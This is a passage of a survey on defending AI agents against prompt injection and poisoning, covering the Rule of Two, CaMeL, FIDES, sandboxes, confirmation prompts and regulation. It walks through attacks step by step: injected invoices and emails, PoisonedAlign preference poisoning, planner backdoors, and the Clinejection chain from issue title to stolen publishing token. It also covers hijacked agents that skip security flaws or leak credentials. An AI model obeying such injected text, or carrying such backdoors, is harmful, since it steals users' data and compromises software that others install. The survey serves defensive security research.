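*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The theft fails if any of them is missing. For example, an agent that can't communicate with the outside world can't send the attacker the private data it finds. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved all three. The outside channel was the easiest to overlook because it worked by displaying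 an image, which few people think of as sending a message.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

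Property C is broader than Willison's third capability, since deleting a file counts even if no data leaves the company. An agent that needs all three properties should have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant:

| Property restricted | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers |
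| B | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with the real inbox |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to everyone else |

An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files. An injection from a web page would still be in its context but could no longer make the agent send the files anywhere.

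The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text and an attacker may take over a trusted account. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), introduced in 2025, lets an agent have all three capabilities but controls how they interact. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task from the user's request and never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan.

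Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that a printing firm emailed on Monday:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program. The program finds Monday's email from the firm, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the email search and stores the message in a variable.
3. The program passes the message to the quarantined model, which has to return an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
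4. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with the people allowed to read them. Any value computed from them inherits these labels.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter gives the tool call and its labels to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny".

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no email tool. The plan has no forwarding step either, and the email can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent follows only paths in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information.

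An attacker who changes the account number on the invoice doesn't need an extra step, so the outcome depends on the policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a rule for payments:

send_money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted).

This rule would stop the theft, but it would also stop the legitimate payment, because the account number and the amount both come from an email. A more practical policy could require the account number to come from the user's saved payees and accept an amount from the email up to some limit. The attacker could then inflate the bill but not redirect the money. For a new supplier, the user would still have to check the account number some other way, such as by phone.

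### CaMeL's security and its cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo by dividing each application's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They set no policies, so the results reflect only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
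| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

These were fixed attacks, but adaptive ones should gain less against CaMeL than against a trained model, because injected text cannot make the planner add a step if the planner never reads it.

That argument holds only if the software keeps untrusted text away from every planner. In the attacks that still succeeded, one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a request to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent included that instruction in the summary it sent to a messaging agent, whose planner trusted the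 whole request and added the email to its plan. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that includes a tool's output. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% for all five models.

CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of work on industrial equipment. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

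Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the program used it anyway. An ordinary agent would have read the reply and might have noticed the substitution. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results, because the planner writes code to process results it will never see.

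### Tracking labels in an ordinary agent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that lets the model choose each action after seeing earlier results. The software gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When it combines x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and

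readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana, Ben and Chloe are allowed to read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev are allowed to read another, only Ben and Chloe are allowed to read a summary of both. A confidentiality policy then lets the agent send the summary only to them. A second policy lets the agent take consequential actions, such as making payments, only if the decision to act is based on trusted data.

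Under these rules, a single email would make the whole conversation untrusted and leave the agent able to do very little. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables that the model can pass to a tool without reading. Sometimes the next step depends on the content, such as when a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner can then ask a quarantined model a question that it can only answer with yes or no. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't fit a new instruction into it.

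Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it. They left out the restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed.

| Application | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
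| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four applications, the agent completed 84% of tasks without checks, 42% with them and 50% with FIDES. FIDES therefore reversed only about a fifth of the drop caused by the checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

The ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks. After reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand, Costa and colleagues counted none for any system with policy checks. They did not count attacks that changed the text of an answer without altering the agent's actions or leaking private data.

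### Systems that extend these designs

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a check can come late in a long task. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach, and searches that map for a path that breaks a rule.

One rule requires the incident response team's approval before an agent isolates a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeLoT shows the planner the path that breaks the rule, and the planner can add the step. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as closing or escalating every ticket before finishing. Because it assumes that loops can run any number of times, it may reject some safe plans.

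Other systems address weaknesses in the original design. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels attached to data across requests, so a file made from an untrusted page remains untrusted in later ones. *Kaer* (2026) lets a planner revise its plan after a failure, but accepts only failure reports chosen from a fixed list. An agent that has read hostile text could report a false failure, but it couldn't add its own words to the report.

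*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the entire program before it sees the screen, so the program has to account for how the task might start and what might go wrong. When the request leaves these details out, the number of possible branches can grow exponentially.

### What can go wrong when the plan is intact

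A user might ask an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. If an instruction in one email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, the agent still follows its plan but sends a useless message. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the message to come from trusted data. But then the agent couldn't send summaries of strangers' emails.

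False content on a screen can reverse an agent's action. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on a CaMeL-style agent that had to upvote a particular forum post. The agent's plan described the button correctly, but a separate model had to find it on the page. The attack used a false notice on the page to give that model the wrong position and make the agent downvote a different post.

Attackers can also choose which branch of a plan an agent follows. If the plan is to pay overdue invoices immediately and hold the others, a false date can determine whether an invoice is paid or held. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't consider this a breach of control-flow integrity, because the planner wrote both branches. They also acknowledge a gap in CaMeL's labels that Garby and colleagues found. Suppose a program sets a variable to "wait" and changes it to "pay" only if an email says the bill is overdue.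 If the email doesn't say that, the variable can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the email.

For some tasks, an agent can't complete its plan until it has read something. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this category, but 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A system that blocks a payment requested in such a file is working as intended, but a user who wanted the bill paid may well switch it off.

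The policies can be wrong too. *SoK* notes that CaMeL depends on correct policies and that several permitted flows may combine into one that nobody intended. For example, one policy might let an agent copy private notes into a shared folder, and another might let it email anything in that folder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) warns that a company with hundreds of tools could accumulate duplicate and inconsistent rules. It also describes leaks that a check on the data itself would miss. For example, if a plan visits a web page a number of times equal to a secret value, the page's owner can learn the value by counting visits.

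Hiding data can also lead to bad decisions that don't break any rules. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but FIDES had hidden the descriptions. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for.

### Sandboxes, allow-lists and narrow permissions

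Older security measures do not require redesigning the agent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list sandboxing, minimal privileges and human approval among the defences for agents that use tools. Each limits the agent's actions regardless of why the model requested them.

Meta suggests running a web research agent in a sandboxed browser where the user isn't logged in to anything, so that a hostile page can't use the user's accounts. The agent then can't do research on sites that require a login. A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of the actions it permits. In Tallam and Miller's example, an agent is allowed to send email, and an injected instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible message.

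An allow-list limits where the agent can send requests. For a travel assistant, Meta recommends opening only addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones the agent wrote itself, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address. But one unsafe entry can make the whole list unsafe. EchoLeak, for example, used an approved Microsoft service. Sites where anyone can post or receive data are poor choices for the list.

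Narrow permissions rarely match a task exactly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem. A company could issue a credential that lets an agent read one mailbox for an hour, or one that lets it pay saved suppliers up to €500. Someone has to define these limits for each kind of task, and they will block some actions that unusual tasks require.

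### Asking the user to confirm

Human confirmation is the most flexible measure because a person can judge an action that no policy anticipated. It works only if people read the requests. Meta says its own rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning. Costa and colleagues say that frequent requests can cause "confirmation fatigue", and Tallam and Miller make the same point, citing earlier research on security fatigue.

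None of them measured how often people approve a hostile action by an agent. The worry is still reasonable, because a user whose agent asks for approval 40 times a day will answer about 10,000 requests in a working year, nearly all of them harmless. Product design also seems to be moving towards fewer interruptions. According to Willison, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for three of its subscription plans in 2026. That change is weak evidence of how carefully people read the requests they still get.

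Tallam and Miller propose asking the user for approval less often. An agent could read public or openly shared data after a basic check, but would need a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change something in the user's own files. Sending email or money would require full checks and stronger approval. They have not tested how this would affect CaMeL's security or the number of tasks it completes.

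The content of the request also matters. A dialog reading "Pay €840 to the printing firm?" would not help with the altered invoice, because the name and amount look right. A dialog that showed the new account number and its source, today's email, would give the user a reason to stop.

### When the planner itself is poisoned

CaMeL protects the planner from hostile text but assumes that the planner itself can be trusted. Costa and colleagues state a similar assumption for FIDES, which treats the model, the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted. Both assumptions fail if the model has been poisoned.

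Hu and colleagues planted a pretraining backdoor with an ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name, which can appear in an employee's own request. A planner that reads only that request would still read the trigger, and its plan could include the command to download and run the attacker's script, which the interpreter would then execute. Labels wouldn't help much either. CaMeLoT, for example, treats text written directly in the plan as trusted.

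CaMeL should give more protection against the rare trigger, which an attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. An email containing the trigger would reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools. That model might return the malicious command as text, but the command would run only if the plan passed it to a tool that runs commands and the policies allowed it. Hu and colleagues did not test their backdoor against CaMeL, so these are inferences from the two designs.

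| Measure | Injected command to download and run a script | Same command from a poisoned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before reading | Blocked, unless the plan runs commands taken from untrusted text | Not blocked |
| Policy based on where data came from | Blocked if the policy covers that tool | Probably not blocked |
| Policy against running any downloaded script | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sandbox without internet access | Download fails | Download fails |
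| Allow-list of web addresses | Download fails, unless the attacker can use a listed site | The same |
| Narrow permissions | Script runs with limited access | The same |
| Human confirmation | Depends on the user noticing | Depends on the user noticing |

The Rule of Two also doesn't account for poisoned models. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent is allowed to access and change production systems because the company filters out untrustworthy input. A poisoned model doesn't need such input, because an employee's own request can contain the trigger. The company would have to treat the model itself as a possible source of hostile instructions and keep restricting its actions even when every document is trustworthy.

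Restricting downloads is the most direct protection against this command, but it interferes with ordinary programming, because coding agents often need to install packages. A company could let its agents download only from an internal collection of packages it has checked, and add new ones when staff ask for them. Relying on users to confirm commands would be riskier, because a user who has just asked the agent to set up a machine may see nothing odd in a command that downloads and runs a script.

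## Attacks that cross from one stage to another

Defences at one stage often depend on the other stages being secure. CaMeL, for example, depends on a planner that nobody has poisoned. An attacker can exploit this by using one stage to attack another. Poisoned training data can make a model easier to inject, and an injection can let an attacker tamper with software that many people install. A hijacked agent's output could also end up in the training data of later models, though the evidence for this is much weaker.

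### Poisoning that makes injection easier

SecAlign trains a model to prefer the answer to the user's instruction over the answer to an inserted one. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, showed that an attacker who can add preference data can teach the opposite. Their method, PoisonedAlign, takes two unrelated requests, p and p′, with good answers r and r′. It joins the requests with a separator z, such as a false statement that the first task is complete, and marks the answer to the second request as the better one:

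(p ⊕ z ⊕ p′, with r′ preferred to r).

Both answers are ordinary, so a reviewer looking for harmful content would find none.

Shao and colleagues added 100 such examples to 1,000 clean ones and trained four open models with DPO. They then tested the models on the seven language tasks that Liu and colleagues had used, with each task serving both as the user's and as the attacker's. An attack counted as successful only if the model completed the attacker's task correctly and did not attempt the user's. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1 for one of the two datasets.

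| Model | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Much of the increase for Llama 3 came from the model ignoring the user's task. When Shao and colleagues also counted responses that addressed both tasks, the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.71. A user is more likely to notice an attack if their request goes unanswered. A developer who ran only standard benchmarks would probably notice nothing, because Llama 3's scores on three of them changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

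The poisoned models also became more vulnerable to separators that were not in the training data. This made the attack hard to detect with BEAT, a defence that looks for backdoor triggers. At a 5% false alarm rate, BEAT caught at least 98% of injections that used the separator from training, but only 12% to 16% of those with no separator.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and many developers now train their models to resist injection. This training directly counters PoisonedAlign, so it might remove the effect, much as safety training removed Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak. An attacker would do better to poison the data used to train that resistance.

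### Backdoors that an injection activates

Injected text can also trigger a conventional backdoor. Shao and colleagues tested this by adapting Rando and Tramèr's method to use the separator as the trigger. The adapted method raised Llama 3's score by 0.11, compared with 0.27 for PoisonedAlign on the same dataset. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger could also reach an agent through injected text.

A trigger doesn't have to look like an instruction, so a detector that searches for instructions could miss it, but the same text would do nothing to a clean model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the person who sends the trigger may not be the one who planted the backdoor. Someone else could discover a trigger and use it long after the original attacker lost interest.

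### From a GitHub issue to an altered package

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The probable cause was a prompt injection in a bug report. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had set up a workflow (a set of commands that GitHub runs automatically) that used Claude to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands.

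The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and worked out how an attacker could exploit it. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes these steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that tells the agent to install a helper tool.
2. The workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt. Claude installs the tool, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The workflow has no permission to publish software, but it shares a cache of saved files with another workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker's code replaces files in the cache.
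4. The nightly workflow loads the altered files. The attacker's code can now steal the tokens for publishing Cline, which also work for ordinary releases.
5. The attacker publishes an altered version, and users install it as an update.

Khan tried only the first two steps, in a copy of the repository. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of the attack on the real repository, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs that attack from archived GitHub records.

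| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title makes Claude run outside code | Khan demonstrated this in the copy, where it worked every time |
| Someone tries it on the real repository | Bargury recovered an issue from 28 January with a similar title |
| The attacker alters the cache | Khan saw characteristic failures in the nightly workflow from 31 January to 3 February |
| The attacker steals a token through the nightly workflow | An inference: Rizwan explains only how this could happen |
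| Someone uses a stolen token to publish an altered package | Rizwan confirms this |

The timing and the matching issue make the full chain likely, but none of the three accounts documents the theft. Bargury attributes the issue to an unknown person who probably copied Khan's tests, which were publicly visible. He suspects this person was a bug hunter rather than a criminal.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but when it replaced its tokens, it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the program, which was available for about eight hours.

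The altered package installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, without asking the user. Cline's own program was unchanged. A researcher at Endor Labs considered the overall impact low (The Hacker News, 2026). The low impact was the attacker's choice, since they could have used the same token to distribute malware.

According to Rizwan, Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens and attaches a signed record of the source code and workflow behind each version. The record would expose a package published with a stolen token, but not one that malicious code had altered inside the genuine release workflow, because the record would still be accurate. Cline therefore also stopped using the shared cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials.

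### Other agents that run automatically on repositories

Cline's mistake was common. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that traces outsiders' text through a workflow. The program flagged 519 of the 13,392 AI-using workflows it was run on. The researchers reviewed these 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, of which 343 were previously unknown. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the reported cases by the time of publication.

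In 419 of the 496 cases, the danger came from a later script that used the model's answer, for example to label an issue. A workflow can therefore be vulnerable even if the model has no tools. The researchers inspected the workflows without attacking them, so the figures don't measure how often a given model would follow an injection.

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven real attacks in temporary repositories on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Each provider's workflows were vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The most effective attacks used an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, in which a repository's owner normally tells the agent how to work. An outsider proposes a change that includes such a file, and the agent loads it as if it were the owner's instructions before reviewing the change.

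Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, resisted every attack in the comparison that came through an issue or the description of a change, but followed both attacks that came through an instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of these attacks. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times, and they note that five failed attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as 43%.

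In one of these attacks, the file contained an instruction not to comment on a certain kind of code, and the agent overlooked a security flaw in the proposed change. Limiting the agent's tools would not prevent this, because the attack works by making the agent leave something out. Combining three inexpensive defences (removing such files, restricting tools and not leaving a credential on disk) reduced successful attacks from nine to two, but the agent then completed four of five ordinary tasks instead of all five. Refusing to review changes from unknown contributors stopped the last two attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks to three.

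Tests in simulated applications can miss these weaknesses. A version of the test in AgentDojo missed ten of 14 attack routes that worked in live workflows, mainly because its simulated computer lacked the credentials that GitHub leaves on a real one.

Attackers are already trying such methods, though rarely. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, proposed changes and comments for text that agents can read but people can't see. They found 43 attacks, 24 of them aimed at agents that the projects themselves ran. The most common goal was to steal credentials. When the researchers replayed the attacks on five models, only one, a small model, followed any of them, and it followed 19%.

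The search doesn't show whether any of the original attacks succeeded. It also leaves out attacks in visible text, such as the issue title in the Cline case, so the true number of attempts is probably higher.

### Output that becomes training data

A hijacked agent's output can remain in use after the attack ends. Nakibly and Babo found a request that a coding agent add a secret reward to a Discord game and disguise it in the code. If the agent had complied and the owner had accepted the change, the code would have entered a public repository, where a crawler could collect it.

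Attackers have a more direct route when a developer trains on conversations from its own product. Shao and colleagues note that a user could inject a second request into their own prompt and give a good rating when the model follows it. Their experiments show the effects of training on such examples, but they constructed the examples themselves and did not submit them through a real feedback system.

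Researchers have shown separately that injections can control what an agent writes, that public comments can enter a corpus, and that planted text can change a model. None of these experiments followed an injection into a later model, so the full chain remains conjecture.

The attacker's text would also have to survive each step. Agents often reword what they read, and Graf and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed most triggers but kept most claims. This route therefore seems better suited to spreading a false claim or a product recommendation than to planting a backdoor.

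*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against treating evidence for each link in an attack chain as evidence for the whole chain. It examines a scenario in which a hidden instruction reaches many agents and later makes them all cause damage at once. It found no public case of such an attack in the evidence it reviewed up to 5 August 2026, but argues that the scenario is technically credible.

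Part of the argument concerns agents that pass hostile text to one another. Suppose there are two kinds of agent. Let a and d be the average number of agents of its own kind that each compromised agent goes on to compromise, and let b and c be the averages for the other kind. The infection grows if

ρ = (a + d)/2 + √(((a − d)/2)² + bc)

is greater than 1. If a and d are 0.6 and b and c are 0.5, for instance, ρ is 1.1, although neither kind could sustain the infection alone. In the paper's example, ρ is 1.092, and isolating the agents and restricting what they store reduces it to 0.381. The inputs are hypothetical, so the calculation is useful for comparing defences but does not predict how a real infection would spread.

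### Comparing the entry points

The table compares the main ways attackers get into a system. The delays and durations are typical values based on how each attack works, not on a single set of measurements.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | Delay before effect | Who it affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | Months | All users of the model and its derivatives | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Retrain without the text, or train against the behaviour if someone has identified it |
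| Post-training data | Contractors, dataset contributors, users who rate answers | Weeks to months | All users of the tuned model | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Return to an earlier version and repeat the training on clean data |
| Downloaded model | Its publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | None for malicious code; until the trigger appears for a backdoor | Everyone who runs it | Until they replace it | Replace the model, and rebuild the computer if code ran |
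| Retrieval store | Anyone who can email the user or edit a document | Until a matching question | Users who ask that question | Until someone deletes the text | Delete every copy and check answers that used it |
| Agent memory | Authors of content the agent reads; other users if they share the memory | Until a later session | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Until someone deletes the note | Delete the note and anything derived from it |
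| Live prompt | Authors of emails, pages or issues | Seconds to minutes | The user, and others the agent can affect | One session, unless something stores the text | End the session, reverse its actions and replace exposed credentials |
| Plug-in | Its author or operator | None, or until an update | Everyone who connects it | Until they remove it | Disconnect it and cancel its access |
| Agent with a route to software releases | Anyone who can open an issue | Hours to weeks | Everyone who installs the software | Until users update | Withdraw the release, clear caches and replace credentials |

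After an attack that crosses stages, the operator has to repair each affected stage. Cline closed the original entry point within half an hour, but the stolen token worked for another eight days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly notes that replacing a model doesn't remove a malicious skill, and that restoring an agent from a backup may bring back a poisoned memory.

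### Who is responsible for preventing these attacks

NIST's taxonomy and the lists from OWASP, a non-profit that promotes software security, are voluntary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say they provide shared vocabulary and categories of defence. NIST classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals and abilities. This classification helps a company decide which team should handle a risk, but it does not make anyone legally responsible for it.

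OWASP writes mainly for application developers. Its 2025 list for language models ranks prompt injection first, supply-chain weaknesses third, data and model poisoning fourth, and excessive agency (too much power to act) sixth. The Cline case involved all of these except poisoned training data or models. A company that assigned each item to a different team could easily miss the connections between them. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which includes hijacked goals and poisoned memory. Neither the taxonomy nor the lists set a compliance deadline.

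Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not name prompt injection, but its general requirement seems broad enough to cover it.

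The Act places this duty on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, even if another company trained the underlying model. Organisations that use the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how it works and report serious incidents.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

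Article 15 would probably not have applied to Cline's agent on either date, because sorting bug reports is not a listed use. For such agents, protection depends largely on the defaults that developers choose. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which text from outsiders could reach a model and, through it, affect something else. The workflow's author had added an effective restriction in only 6.4% of them, while 38% had one built into the AI component. The researchers therefore recommend that developers of these components block outsiders by default.
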